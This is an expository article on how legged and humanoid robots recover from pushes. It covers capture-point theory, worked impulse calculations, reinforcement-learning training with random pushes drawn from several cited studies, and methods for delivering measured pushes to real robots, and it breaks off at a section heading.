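# Push-Recovery Testing of Legged Robots, and What Manipulation and Agent Research Can Take From It

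## How a legged robot keeps its balance when pushed

Push-recovery testing measures how well a legged robot keeps its balance when an outside force strikes it. Most legged robots have four legs or two, and the two-legged ones are usually humanoids, with a torso and arms. A humanoid collapses when its motors are off, and with them on it stands only as long as a program keeps correcting its posture. Pushing it on the chest shows within a second or two how much the program can correct. Engineers push robots by hand in the laboratory, occasionally with a machine, and most often in simulators, where applying a force to the robot's body takes a line or two of code.

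A legged robot's controller is the program that reads its sensors, mainly the angles and speeds of the joints and a gyroscope in the body, and turns the readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers build controllers in two broad ways. One kind, the model-based controller, contains equations for the robot's motion and solves them repeatedly as the robot moves. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a simulated G1, a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. One layer plans the forces under the feet and the positions of the next steps every 10 milliseconds, and a layer below converts that plan into joint torques 500 times a second.

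The other kind of controller is a neural network called a policy, trained by trial and error through reinforcement learning. The network tries movements, a formula called the reward scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. A robot with an untrained policy falls constantly, so training takes place in simulation, usually with random pushes, and engineers then copy the finished network onto the real robot. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (Poddar, McCrory and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy for the Unitree H1-2, another humanoid. Its inputs are the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and its own previous command. It outputs a target angle for every joint, 50 times a second on the real robot.

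A push is a brief external force on the robot's body. Its size is usually given as an impulse, the force multiplied by the time it acts, in newton-seconds (N·s). Impulse equals the change in momentum, so a push of 10 N·s on a 35 kg robot changes its speed by 10/35, or about 0.29 metres per second, whether the push was hard and short or softer and somewhat longer.

The force of a push can be misleading without its duration. *Standing push recovery*, a project page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, describes a simulated humanoid that keeps its feet in place under a force of 9000 N, roughly the weight of a small car. That force lasts one millisecond, so its impulse (force multiplied by duration) is only 9 N·s. The G1 controller of Li and colleagues withstood a forward push of 245 N for 0.12 seconds, an impulse of 29.4 N·s, which is more than three times as large.

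### The inverted pendulum and the capture point

Whether a given impulse topples a robot depends on where its feet are and how fast it tips. The standard way to work this out is the linear inverted pendulum. This model replaces the robot by a single point that carries all the mass, the centre of mass, and keeps that point at a constant height z above flat ground. A weightless leg connects it to a support point p. On a real foot, p is the centre of pressure, the place where the ground's upward force on the sole effectively acts, and the controller can move it between heel and toe by turning the ankle. With x for the horizontal position of the centre of mass and g for gravity, the model is one equation:

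acceleration of x = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/z)

The further the centre of mass has moved from its support, the harder gravity accelerates it away, as with a broom balanced on a palm. The natural frequency, ω, is a constant that determines how quickly the robot falls. It is about 3.7 per second for a centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground. A taller robot has a smaller ω and tips more slowly.

Position alone does not settle whether the robot is in trouble, because a robot that leans forward may already be swinging back. The useful quantity combines position with velocity v:

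ξ = x + v/ω

This is the capture point. Its rate of change is v plus the acceleration divided by ω. Substituting the pendulum equation gives v + ω(x − p), which is the same as ω(ξ − p). The speed of the capture point therefore depends only on how far it is from the support, and the solution is an exponential:

ξ(t) = p + (ξ0 − p)e^(ωt)

Here ξ0 is the capture point at the start. If the support lies exactly under the capture point, ξ0 − p is zero and the capture point stays where it is. The centre of mass always moves towards the capture point, at speed ω(ξ − x), so it comes to rest above the foot. The capture point is so named because it is the spot on the ground where the robot must place its support to stop. If the support is anywhere else, the gap between it and the capture point grows, doubling about every 0.19 seconds at a centre-of-mass height of 0.7 m.

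*Capture point* (2006), a conference paper from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and the Honda Research Institute USA, brought the idea to humanoid push recovery. The idea has lasted because it reduces the balance of a machine with dozens of joints to whether one point lies within the outline of a foot.

In the pendulum model, a push that is short compared with 1/ω (about 0.27 seconds at this height) leaves x unchanged and changes v by J/m, where J is the impulse and m is the mass. This moves the capture point by J/(mω). A 0.12-second push has nearly the same effect as an instantaneous push of the same impulse delivered at its midpoint.

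Impulse is the wrong measure for long pushes. A steady force of 20 N on a 35 kg robot, applied at the height of its centre of mass for ten seconds, adds up to 200 N·s, yet the robot can resist it indefinitely by shifting its centre of pressure 4 cm forward. A test report therefore needs the force and the duration, which together determine the impulse.

### Ankles, hips, steps and hands

Researchers in biomechanics and robotics classify responses to a push by what the body changes. The mildest is the ankle strategy, in which the controller turns the ankles to move the centre of pressure towards the toes, or towards the heels if the push came from the front. The capture point always moves away from the centre of pressure, so moving the centre of pressure beyond the capture point drives the capture point back. This works only while the capture point is over the foot, because the centre of pressure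 cannot move past the foot's edge.

The hip strategy gives the robot some extra margin for recovery. The robot rotates its torso forward at the hips, in the direction of the push, and the reaction at the ground slows the centre of mass. This adds a term to the pendulum equation, the rate of change of the body's angular momentum divided by mz. The gain is modest because the torso has to stop turning before the hip reaches the end of its range. *Unified Push Recovery Fundamentals* (McGreavy, Yuan and colleagues) uses a formula in which this extra margin cannot exceed the largest torso torque divided by the robot's weight.

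Robots and people can also change the height of the centre of mass, for instance by rising onto the toes, which converts some forward speed into height. When none of this is enough, they step. A step moves the area of support, which shifts the range of places where the centre of pressure can go. If stepping is not enough either, the robot can brace itself with its hands.

These responses are less separate in people than they are in the list. McGreavy and colleagues pushed four participants fifteen times each at the tailbone, using a device that recorded the force, while cameras tracked their movement. The impulses ranged from 12.1 to 55.5 N·s, with a mean of 35.9. The participants did not know when each push would come or how strong it would be. The researchers then set thresholds for each response (heel lift, torso rotation, upward speed of the centre of mass, foot movement) and marked which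 responses were active at each moment.

People often used several responses in the same trial. They used the weaker responses for small pushes, added stronger ones for larger pushes, and skipped straight to the stronger ones for the largest. The largest impulse at which each response appeared, scaled for participant size, was 52 for shifting pressure under the foot, 59 for rotating the torso, 72 for rising and 77 for stepping. The figure for stepping is not an upper limit, because the data include only single-step recoveries. All the pushes were along the front-to-back line, so the ranking does not cover pushes from the side.

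### A worked example, and stopping within N steps

This example assumes rough values for a small humanoid: a mass of 35 kg, a centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground, and toes 0.1 m ahead of the centre of mass. Dividing the impulse of a push by mω, which is about 131 kg/s here, gives the jump in the capture point.

An impulse of 10 N·s from behind moves the capture point forward about 8 cm, which is 2 cm short of the toes. The controller shifts the centre of pressure to the toes, which returns the capture point to where it started in a little under 0.4 seconds, so the robot does not need to step. The robot can absorb at most 13 N·s this way.

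An impulse of 30 N·s moves the capture point about 0.23 m, which is 13 cm past the toes. To make up those 13 cm with the hips alone, the robot would need a torso torque of at least 44 N·m by the ceiling above, and in practice a good deal more. Otherwise it must step, and quickly, because the capture point moves away from the center of pressure exponentially. Even if the center of pressure is at the toes from the first instant, the capture point is 0.50 m out after 0.3 seconds, the duration of a quick step. A foot that lands 0.4 m ahead of its old position, with its toes reaching to 0.5 m, just covers it. If the step takes 0.4 seconds, the capture point is 0.68 m out when the foot lands.

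The same arithmetic tells us how much further steps help. Koolen, de Boer and colleagues (2012), in *Capturability-based analysis and control of legged locomotion, part 1*, developed the general theory for three simple gait models. In their vocabulary a robot is N-step capturable if it can come to a stop in N steps or fewer, so zero-step capturable means that the capture point is still over the foot. To find the limit for N steps one works backwards. After the first step, the capture point must lie close enough to the new foot for N − 1 further steps to finish the job. If the toe is r ahead of the reference point of the foot, the longest step is L and each step takes time T, the largest distance dN from which N steps suffice is

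dN = r + (dN−1 + L − r)e^(−ωT), starting from d0 = r

For the assumed robot, with 0.3 seconds per step and no help from the hips, that gives these limits:

| Steps allowed | Largest impulse, steps up to 0.25 m | Largest impulse, steps up to 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 N·s | 13 N·s |
| One | 24 N·s | 30 N·s |
| Two | 27 N·s | 36 N·s |
| Any number | 29 N·s | 38 N·s |

The first step provides most of the benefit, and each further step adds less than the one before. Step length also matters. McGreavy and colleagues list a step length of 0.25 m for the robot in their calculations, whose dimensions they took from the humanoid Valkyrie, and 0.5 m for people. With 0.25 m steps, the robot cannot recover from a 30 N·s push however many it takes, but with 0.4 m steps it needs only one.

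Delay also makes a push harder to recover from, because the capture point moves away exponentially. If the centre of pressure stays directly under the body until the controller reacts, the 10 N·s push, which needed no step, carries the capture point beyond the toes after 0.07 seconds. Poddar and colleagues simulated command delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds during training. In this model, a 40-millisecond delay lowers the largest push the robot can withstand without stepping from 13 N·s to about 11.

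### A policy trained with the capture point in its reward

Most learned policies contain no pendulum model. They are rewarded for things like staying upright or following a commanded speed, and they learn to step or move their hips when doing so increases the reward. Poddar and colleagues instead build the pendulum theory into the reward. One term has the form exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the capture point and the edge of the area under the feet, and σ sets how sharply the reward falls off. Another term does the same for the centre of mass.

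During training, the capture point also went to the critic, a second network that estimates how well the current situation will turn out and guides the policy's learning. The policy that runs on the robot never receives it. The printed reward formula squares d, which is negative inside the feet and positive outside. Squaring removes the sign, so the reward as printed is highest when the capture point is on the edge of the feet and falls as the point moves toward the middle, where the robot is safer. The accompanying text instead describes a penalty for leaving the feet, so the code may well treat the inside differently.

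The researchers then pushed the simulated robot as it stood, with increasing force:

| Force | Response |
|---|---|
| 50–100 N | Ankles |
| 100–200 N | Hips |
| 200–300 N | A step |
| 300 N and above | Bracing with the hands, then standing up again |

This is the order that classical analysis predicts, and nobody scripted the contacts. The force bands are hard to apply to other robots because the paper doesn't give the duration of the test pushes. Training pushes lasted 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. If the test pushes did too, the switch from hips to feet at 200 N happened at an impulse of anywhere from 20 to 40 N·s.

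The researchers repeated the pushes in MuJoCo, a simulator with stricter friction and damping, using five starting poses and forces up to 500 N. Under 200 N, the robot recovered from standing and squatting poses in more than half of the trials, where recovery meant being up and nearly still for at least a second. The first simulator had shown orderly hip and stepping responses at that force, but in MuJoCo recovery was no longer assured. From sitting and lying poses, the robot recovered in less than 25% of trials beyond 100 N, as expected, since it had to get up and resist the push at the same time.

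It is unclear how much the capture-point terms contributed. Poddar and colleagues trained a reduced policy for comparison, and all of its episodes ended because the robot stayed down, against about 7% for the full policy. But they acknowledge that they removed the capture-point reward, the critic's extra inputs and the staged training programme all at once. The comparison also tested getting up from the floor, so it gives little evidence about whether the capture-point reward helps a standing robot handle pushes. On the real H1-2, the full policy withstood pushes by hand, with visible rises in ankle and hip torque, but the researchers did not measure the force or impulse of those pushes.

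### Direction, and which foot is on the ground

Everything so far treats the push as a number along one line. A walking robot is on one foot much of the time, and a foot is longer than it is wide. Li and colleagues tested this on their simulated G1. While it walked forward at 0.1 m/s they applied a force to the torso for 0.12 seconds, always at the same moment, 15 seconds into the run. Starting from 80 N, they raised the force until some part of the robot other than a foot touched the ground. The largest forces from which it recovered, with the impulses that follow from the duration, were:

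| Direction of push | Force | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 245 N | 29.4 N·s |
| Backward | 205 N | 24.6 N·s |
| Left to right | 175 N | 21.0 N·s |
| Right to left | 80 N | 9.6 N·s |

Two pushes from opposite sides, on the same robot with the same controller, differ by more than a factor of two. Li and colleagues attribute this to the robot having its weight on its left leg when the push began. This is plausible because a push to the right moves the body towards the side where the free right foot is about to land, so a slightly wider step can catch it. A push to the left moves the body out over the edge of the standing foot, and the right foot would have to cross in front of the left leg to help.

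If that is the whole explanation, the same push half a gait cycle later, with the right leg on the ground, should swap the two figures. Li and colleagues pushed at only one moment in the cycle, so they could not check this, and some of the gap may come from something else in the controller or gait. The lower figure is also the force at which their series of pushes began.

The paper's abstract gives push thresholds of 245 N forward and 175 N sideways. The sideways figure is about twice what the robot could withstand in its worse direction. A single threshold reported without the push's direction and its timing in the stride can be off by as much as the difference between a good controller and a poor one.

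The absolute values probably also overstate real-world performance. The controller received the exact force of the push as an input, which a real robot would have to estimate, and Li and colleagues have not yet tested the controller on hardware. They acknowledge both limits, along with the low walking speed.

### What the pendulum leaves out

Some omissions make the simple model too pessimistic. It has no arms or swinging torso, and its centre of mass stays at a constant height, so it leaves out the hip and toe responses that people routinely use. It also assumes flat ground. Caron, Escande and colleagues removed this assumption by extending the analysis to a variable-height inverted pendulum, which lets a simulated robot walk over uneven terrain.

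Other omissions make the pendulum model too optimistic. It leaves out the limit that friction puts on braking. In the 30 N·s example, the foot lands about a quarter of a metre ahead of the centre of mass, and braking from there takes a horizontal force of 0.36 times the robot's weight, so the foot slides if the floor's friction coefficient is below 0.36. Engineers do plan for floors this slippery: Poddar and colleagues trained on simulated floors with coefficients down to 0.3. The model also leaves out the impact when the new foot lands. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the vertical force on the stepping leg reached about 1900 N at touchdown after the 175 N push.

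A model that treats the robot as a single point of mass also leaves out the height of the push. In MuJoCo trials by Poddar and colleagues, recovery was best for pushes 0.2 m below their reference height and worst for pushes 0.6 m above it. A high push rotates the body as well as moving it, and a single point cannot rotate.

Researchers have added several of these factors back into the models. Schuller et al. (2026) extended a three-dimensional version of capture-point theory to include limits on the forces a foot can exert on the ground. They used it to derive a push-recovery method that combines ankle, hip, height and stepping responses, and tested the method on the real humanoid TORO. *Stability region based analysis of walking and push recovery control* (2021) replaces the point mass with a humanoid's full dynamics and the limits of its joints and motors. From these it computes the states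 in which the robot can keep its balance on one foot or two and the states from which it can still take a step. The computation covers only the front-to-back plane, so it leaves out the sideways pushes to which the walking G1 was most vulnerable.

A controller can also tolerate the model's errors instead of removing them. The controller in *Omnidirectional Capture Steps* (Missura, 2013) uses the point-mass model to calculate a recovery step, aiming to stop the robot in a single step. Because of joint limits, delays and imperfect motors, the real step often absorbs less of the push than calculated. The controller then recalculates from the robot's new state, and the next step absorbs the rest.

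## Training a controller with random pushes

Most learned policies get their recovery steps from random shoves during simulated training. Engineers add a few lines of code that jolt each robot at intervals and leave the rest of the training unchanged. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this method that later projects copied. The paper focuses mainly on training speed. The team trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics card, and published the code as legged_gym.

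### The training loop

Thousands of copies of the robot train in parallel in one simulation. The default in LeggedGym-Ex, a later codebase of the same type, is 4,096 (*legged_robot_config.py*). Each copy gets a random command, such as walking forward at a certain speed. Fifty times a second, the policy sets new joint targets and the simulator moves the robot. The reward depends mainly on how closely the robot follows its command.

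Every 10 seconds, Rudin and colleagues changed the speed of the robot's body by up to 1 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 1 m/s sideways. In outline, the loop is:

```
every 0.02 s, for each simulated robot:
    if 10 s have passed since the last push:
        forward speed  += random value between -1 and 1 m/s
        sideways speed += random value between -1 and 1 m/s
    joint targets = policy(sensor readings) + exploration noise
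    advance the physics by 0.02 s
    reward = command tracking - penalties (torque, collisions, ...)
    if the body hits the ground: end the episode
    if 20 s have passed: end the episode, add expected future reward
every 25 steps:
    adjust the policy towards actions that earned more than expected
```

The robot restarts after a fall or at the 20-second limit, but only a fall should count against the policy. The penalty for falling is the loss of all later reward. When a robot reaches the time limit, Rudin and colleagues therefore add the critic's estimate of the reward it would have gone on to receive.

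Codebases differ in how they time the push. Rofunc, a robot-learning library, converts an interval in seconds into a number of control steps. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking* pushes each robot at random, with a 1 in 750 chance at every step after the first 50 of an episode. At 50 steps a second, that averages one push every 15 seconds.

All of these are velocity pushes, meaning the simulator changes the body's velocity instantly instead of applying a force over time. For the 35 kg humanoid in the earlier example, a change of 1 m/s is equivalent to an impulse of 35 N·s and moves the capture point by 1/ω, about 0.27 m, which is more than the robot could absorb with a single 0.4 m step. Most pushes are milder, because if the code samples the range uniformly, half of them change the speed along a given axis by less than 0.5 m/s. The shift in the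 capture point doesn't depend on mass, so the same setting is about equally hard for a light robot and a heavy one of the same height, whereas a fixed force would be much harder on the light one.

Training only on velocity pushes also gives a policy no direct practice with pushes high on the body, because a change in horizontal speed moves the whole robot without turning it. Poddar and colleagues' robot recovered worst from high pushes.

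With 4,000 robots, 1,500 policy updates and 25 steps between updates, each robot trains for 750 simulated seconds and receives about 75 pushes, for a total of around 300,000 pushes across the run.

### Why the policy learns to recover

Reinforcement learning improves a policy only in the situations that come up during training. A robot that walks well stays close to its normal stride, so it almost never tips left at 0.8 m/s with its right foot in the air, for example. The network still outputs a command in that state, but training has not corrected it. Random pushes create many such states at every point of the stride.

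The ordinary rewards are enough to train recovery, without a separate term for pushes. When a push knocks the robot off its commanded speed, it earns little until it returns to that speed, and if it falls it earns nothing further. The algorithm adds a small random variation, called exploration noise, to the policy's output. This makes some attempts end better than others, and training makes the better ones more likely.

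Exploration noise is a mild disturbance, so a policy can have some resistance to pushes without training on them. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged Unitree robot, without any pushes. In simulation, the trotting policies withstood a steady sideways force of about 50 N for five seconds, and the pacing policies withstood about 43 N. The real robot also reacted to forceful shoves, but they had no equipment to apply a known force to it.

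A cleaner test of the explanation comes from Carroll, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SCDP*. They first trained an expert policy for the G1 humanoid by reinforcement learning. They then recorded the expert at work in simulation and trained a second network to imitate the recordings. The second network gets no rewards and does no trial and error, so everything it learns about recovery has to come from the states in the recordings. Carroll and colleagues varied those, with or without pushes every 1 to 3 seconds and with different amounts of random noise in the expert's actions. The test applied velocity pushes of up to 0.5 m/s, also every 1 to 3 seconds, and counted the trials in which the robot kept its balance:

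| Noise in the recordings | Standing, pushes recorded | Standing, no pushes | Walking at 1 m/s, pushes recorded | Walking at 1 m/s, no pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 18.7% |
| 0.06 | 99.3% | 78.4% | 98.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.12 | 87.1% | 81.6% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.18 | 97.5% | 82.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 0.24 | 88.2% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

Without noise, a policy trained with pushes nearly always stays up, while one trained without them usually falls. When the robot walks, enough noise closes this gap, as one would expect if the benefit comes from exposure to off-balance states, whatever produces them. When the robot stands, pushes still help at every noise level. But the standing column also drops from 99.3% to 87.1% and climbs back to 97.5% for no obvious reason, so a ten-point gap there may just be variation between training runs.

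The best data from reinforcement learning come from a humanoid that walks while using its hands. *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026) compares the full training method with a variant that had no random forces on the hands. The variant matched the full method only at the lowest test force. With a 60 N push to the robot's base, it succeeded in 20% of episodes, compared with 37 to 38% for the full method. With a 60 N push to a crouching robot, it succeeded in 22%, compared with 76 to 81%. Training with forces on the hands therefore also helped the robot withstand pushes elsewhere on its body. It did not help against a steady load, where the variant did 4.4 points better in a like-for-like comparison.

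*HAFO* (2025) compares a humanoid policy trained with applied forces to a version trained without them, testing both with one-second and constant forces from eight directions. The force-trained policy tolerated more force "in most directions".

### How large, how often, and when to start

Recent push settings vary considerably. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross monkey bars using small, frequent velocity pushes. They also applied separate forces and torques to the torso, which supply some of the rotation that a horizontal velocity push lacks. *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) keeps the 1 m/s maximum of Rudin and colleagues but halves the interval between pushes. It turns off all randomization for evaluation, so its results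 do not show what the pushes contributed. Poddar and colleagues instead used forces of set duration, as did *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), a study of the two-legged robot Cassie. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose pushes large enough to knock the robot down.

| Source | Robot | Push in training | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
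| Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal, four legs | Up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis | Every 10 s |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* | Cassie, two legs | Up to 20 N and 5 N·m | Lasts 0.1–3 s (walking), 0.1–1 s (running) |
| Poddar and colleagues | H1-2 humanoid | 50–300 N for 0.1–0.2 s | Large pushes once the robot is upright |
| *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* | Humanoid | Up to 1 m/s, horizontal | Every 5 s |
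| Ongan and colleagues | PM-01 humanoid | Up to 0.5 m/s; also up to 25 N and 10 N·m on the torso | Every 0–5 s; forces every 0–20 s |
| Fu and colleagues | Tiangong 3.0 humanoid | Up to 5 m/s forwards or backwards, 3 m/s sideways, 4 rad/s turning | Every 15–20 s |

Published push settings can be unclear. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) lists a "push duration" of 1 to 3 seconds for pushes applied as a change in body velocity. Such a change is instantaneous, so the figure is presumably the time between pushes. The chosen range of push strengths also affects which controller looks best. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the controller that performed best within the 150 N training range did not perform best under stronger pushes.

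A robot that cannot yet stand learns little from a hard shove, so some projects use a curriculum, which raises the difficulty gradually. *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain* (2020) adds pushes only after the policy has finished the other stages of training. It then applies random forces and torques about 2.5 times a second and raises their limit linearly to its final value. The Cassie study likewise recommends adding pushes only after the policy can cope with random variation in the robot's physics.

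*HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid against forces on its wrists and gives each simulated robot its own force level, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1. The level rises by 0.02 after an episode longer than four seconds and falls by 0.02 after a shorter one, so reaching full force takes at least 50 successful episodes. One robot in five never experiences any force, which keeps unloaded walking in the training data and stops the policy from relying on the external force to hold itself up.

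### Pushes that cause a fall

With most push settings, a robot that reacts well can stay on its feet. Fu and colleagues, however, wanted one policy that could walk, fall, get up and keep walking, so they needed the robot to fall during training. If every value in their push range is equally likely, only about one push in fifteen stays within the 1 m/s limits that Rudin and colleagues used. In the pendulum model, with the centre of mass at 0.7 m, a push of 5 m/s moves the capture point about 1.35 m, far beyond the reach of a single step.

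When the robot falls, training continues but the reward changes. While its torso is at least 0.9 m high and nearly vertical, the robot earns reward for following its speed command. Otherwise, it earns reward for raising its torso towards 1.26 m. A further reward comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's movements from reference movements. Fu and colleagues derived these references from human recordings, and they show either walking or getting up, depending on the robot's posture. Half of all episodes begin from a moment in a get-up recording, anywhere from fully fallen to nearly upright.

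A robot is unlikely to discover how to get up by chance, so the simulator also pulls its head upwards while it is down. The pull starts at 400 N, roughly 60% of the weight of the 64.5 kg robot. Once the robot succeeds in more than 80% of its attempts, the pull shrinks by 20 N at each restart from a fallen state until it is gone, which took about 1,900 training iterations. Without the pull, the success rate did not pass 80% until about iteration 16,900, and the final rate was slightly lower, at 91.5% compared with 95.5%. A stronger initial pull of 600 N did no better, finishing at 92.0%. These are single training runs, so the differences in final success rate are weak evidence, but the difference in learning time is large.

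Fu and colleagues then removed parts of the motion reward and tested each variant in simulation. The push test applied 1,600 to 2,000 N to the torso for 0.3 seconds, an impulse of 480 to 600 N·s. A trial counted as a recovery only if the robot stood up after its fall and then followed its command again.

| Variant | Error in walking speed | Gets up from the floor | Recovers after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
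| Task rewards only, no reference movements | 0.07 m/s | 0% | 8% |
| One mixed set of reference movements | 0.86 m/s | 95% | 92% |
| References chosen by posture | 0.15 m/s | 90% | 93% |
| Full ReLoco, with a separate score for each behaviour | 0.13 m/s | 97% | 97% |

The variant in the first row never learned to get up, even though Fu and colleagues left its task rewards unchanged, including the one for raising the torso. This qualifies the explanation of why pushes work, because putting a robot into a difficult state helps only if exploration can find a way out that earns more reward. A recovery step is a small change to a step the robot already takes, but getting up needs a long sequence of unfamiliar contacts. All four variants trained with pushes, so the table does not show how much the falls contributed.

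Fu and colleagues kicked the real robot 47 times while it was standing. It fell and got up by itself 34 times, stayed on its feet five times, and shut down to protect its hardware eight times. They also kicked it 21 times while it was walking or running. It stayed on its feet 16 times, fell but got up and resumed its motion four times, and shut down to protect its hardware once. They did not measure the force of the kicks and say that the trials do not establish a maximum recoverable push.

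### Random forces and randomized physics

Training usually combines random pushes with domain randomization, which varies friction, mass, sensor noise and similar properties so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulated robot and the real one. This is also called dynamics randomization when the varied properties are those of the robot's physics. Domain randomization takes work because someone must choose each property and its range.

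In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) asked whether random forces could replace dynamics randomization. Their method, random force injection, came from earlier work on robot arms and adds a small random force to the simulated equations of motion at every time step. Delays, friction and wrong mass estimates make a robot move differently than the policy expects, and a random force has a similar effect without requiring anyone to identify the cause.

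Applying the forces to ANYmal's body worked poorly, for reasons discussed with the drawbacks below, so Campanaro and colleagues applied changing random torques to the joints instead. They also tried giving each joint a constant random torque offset, drawn once per episode, to imitate a payload or a misplaced joint. Their preferred mixture, ERFI-50, applies the changing torques to half the simulated robots and the constant offset to the other half.

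They tested the policies on stairs in a different simulator, changing one condition at a time, with 50 staircases per setting. When they varied the mass of the robot's body, ERFI-50 and the constant offset alone both had success rates averaging 53% better than the constantly changing torques. Both came close to a policy with full dynamics randomization and a learned model of the motors, and sometimes beat it. ERFI-50 policies then worked on the real ANYmal and on the smaller Unitree A1. So random forces can replace much of the tuning, at least for these robots. But the constant offset provided most of the benefit, and it resembles a heavier load more than a push.

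Xie and colleagues had already questioned whether randomization was needed. Their Laikago policies walked on the real robot without it, even though an earlier project with the same robot model had failed to transfer its policies directly. They traced the difference to design choices. Policies that received no measurement of the body's velocity failed on the real robot, as did policies with very stiff joint control, and dynamics randomization did not fix either problem. They concluded that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. It did help in one case, where a policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds, compared with 17 for a policy trained without them.

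That conclusion covers mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. Xie and colleagues left pushes out of the main comparison to see whether randomizing some properties would improve robustness to others, and it did not. The pacing policy without velocity measurements withstood a sideways force of 22 N when trained without randomization and about 13 N when trained with it. In one extra experiment, they trained such policies with sideways pushes, but the policies still fell sideways on the robot.

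Pushes could not help there because the capture point depends on the body's velocity. A policy that cannot estimate its velocity cannot determine where to step, however many pushes it trains on. A history of sensor readings can make that estimate possible. The final policy of Carroll and colleagues also has no velocity measurement, but it takes several past time steps as input, and it passed 99.8% of its push trials in simulation.

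### What push training costs

A policy maximizes its average reward over everything that happens in training, pushes included, and this sets a price on caution. Suppose a cautious gait gives up an amount c of reward per second in ordinary walking but lowers the chance of falling by Δp at each push. If pushes arrive λ times per second and a fall forfeits reward F, the cautious gait pays off when

λ · Δp · F > c

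More frequent pushes make the policy more careful even when they are no stronger. Suppose caution prevents one fall in ten pushes, and a fall loses as much reward as five seconds of ordinary walking provides. Caution then saves half a second's worth of reward per push, so the policy should accept a loss of up to 5% in ordinary walking reward if pushes come every 10 seconds, and up to 25% if they come every 2 seconds.

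Campanaro and colleagues first applied random forces to ANYmal's body at every time step. Once the limits exceeded 5 N (about 2% of the weight of the robot's main body) or 3 N·m, the policy settled on pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together. The gait resisted disturbances well, but it wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot.

The Cassie study describes similar trade-offs but doesn't quantify them. Frequent pushes during walking gave the policy too much practice at disturbed walking and impaired its normal gait. Long pushes during running stopped it from learning to run properly, which is why the running pushes in the table are shorter. Pushes completely prevented the policy from learning to jump or to go from moving to standing, so the researchers removed them for those skills.

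A plausible reason these controllers have trouble standing still is that a robot already stepping in place can put a foot down sooner after a push. A tenth of a second can determine whether the step reaches far enough. Without a reward for standing still, constant stepping is a sensible response to frequent pushes, but it is a nuisance in a robot that has to stand at a workbench.

The measured performance losses come from related techniques. With dynamics randomization, the top speed of Xie and colleagues' trotting robot fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, in simulation and on hardware, but their randomization did not include pushes. In ReLoco, the variant that never learned to get up had a speed-tracking error of 0.07 m/s, compared with 0.13 m/s for the full policy. That difference comes from the reference movements, since Fu and colleagues did not vary the pushes.

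## Delivering a measured push to a real robot

A simulator applies exactly the push an engineer specifies. On a real robot, a person or a machine has to touch the body, and the size of the push depends on the pusher, the point of contact and how the robot yields. Most pushes on real robots therefore have no published size, including the hand pushes by Poddar and colleagues and the kicks by Fu and colleagues.

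### Hands, feet, ropes and balls

*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) lists the methods laboratories have used for decades: pushing robots by hand, kicking them, dragging them with ropes, poking them with hockey sticks, throwing yoga balls at them and swinging heavier balls into them.

A person pushing a robot feels it move and adjusts without thinking, following through if it yields and easing off if it starts to topple, so the force and duration of the push depend partly on the robot. The pull of a rope changes as the robot steps towards or away from the person holding it, and a thrown ball arrives at a different speed and lands on a different spot each time. This variation matters little when the aim is to show that a robot can recover from a shove, but it makes two controllers hard to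 compare, because the pushes may differ by more than the controllers do.

Weng and colleagues set three requirements for a better device. It should be adaptive, meaning it works with many kinds of robot. It should be repeatable, meaning it adds no randomness of its own, so nearly identical settings give nearly identical impacts. And it should be fair, meaning the device and its settings alone determine the impact, whatever the robot's mechanics or controller. A human hand is adaptive, but it is neither repeatable nor fair. A tester can easily push a little more gently on a robot that is expensive or that they built.

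Pushes in simulation are repeatable, but Weng and colleagues point out that they are often unrealistic. The simulated force usually keeps the same direction while the robot's body turns, and it follows a simple pattern such as a single spike. To copy such a push in the laboratory, a tester would have to control the moment and duration of contact with a robot that is moving and reacting.

Other industries solved part of this problem long ago. Since the 1890s, engineers have swung a weighted pendulum from a known height into a piece of material to measure how much energy it absorbs when it breaks, and glassmakers do something similar with a ball on a string. The drop height determines the impact speed, so nobody needs to measure the speed. Weng and colleagues object that gravity limits the speed and that such rigs suit small, stationary targets. A pendulum has to drop 1 m to reach 4.4 m/s and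 more than 5 m to reach 10 m/s.

### A ram, a humanoid and 36 impacts

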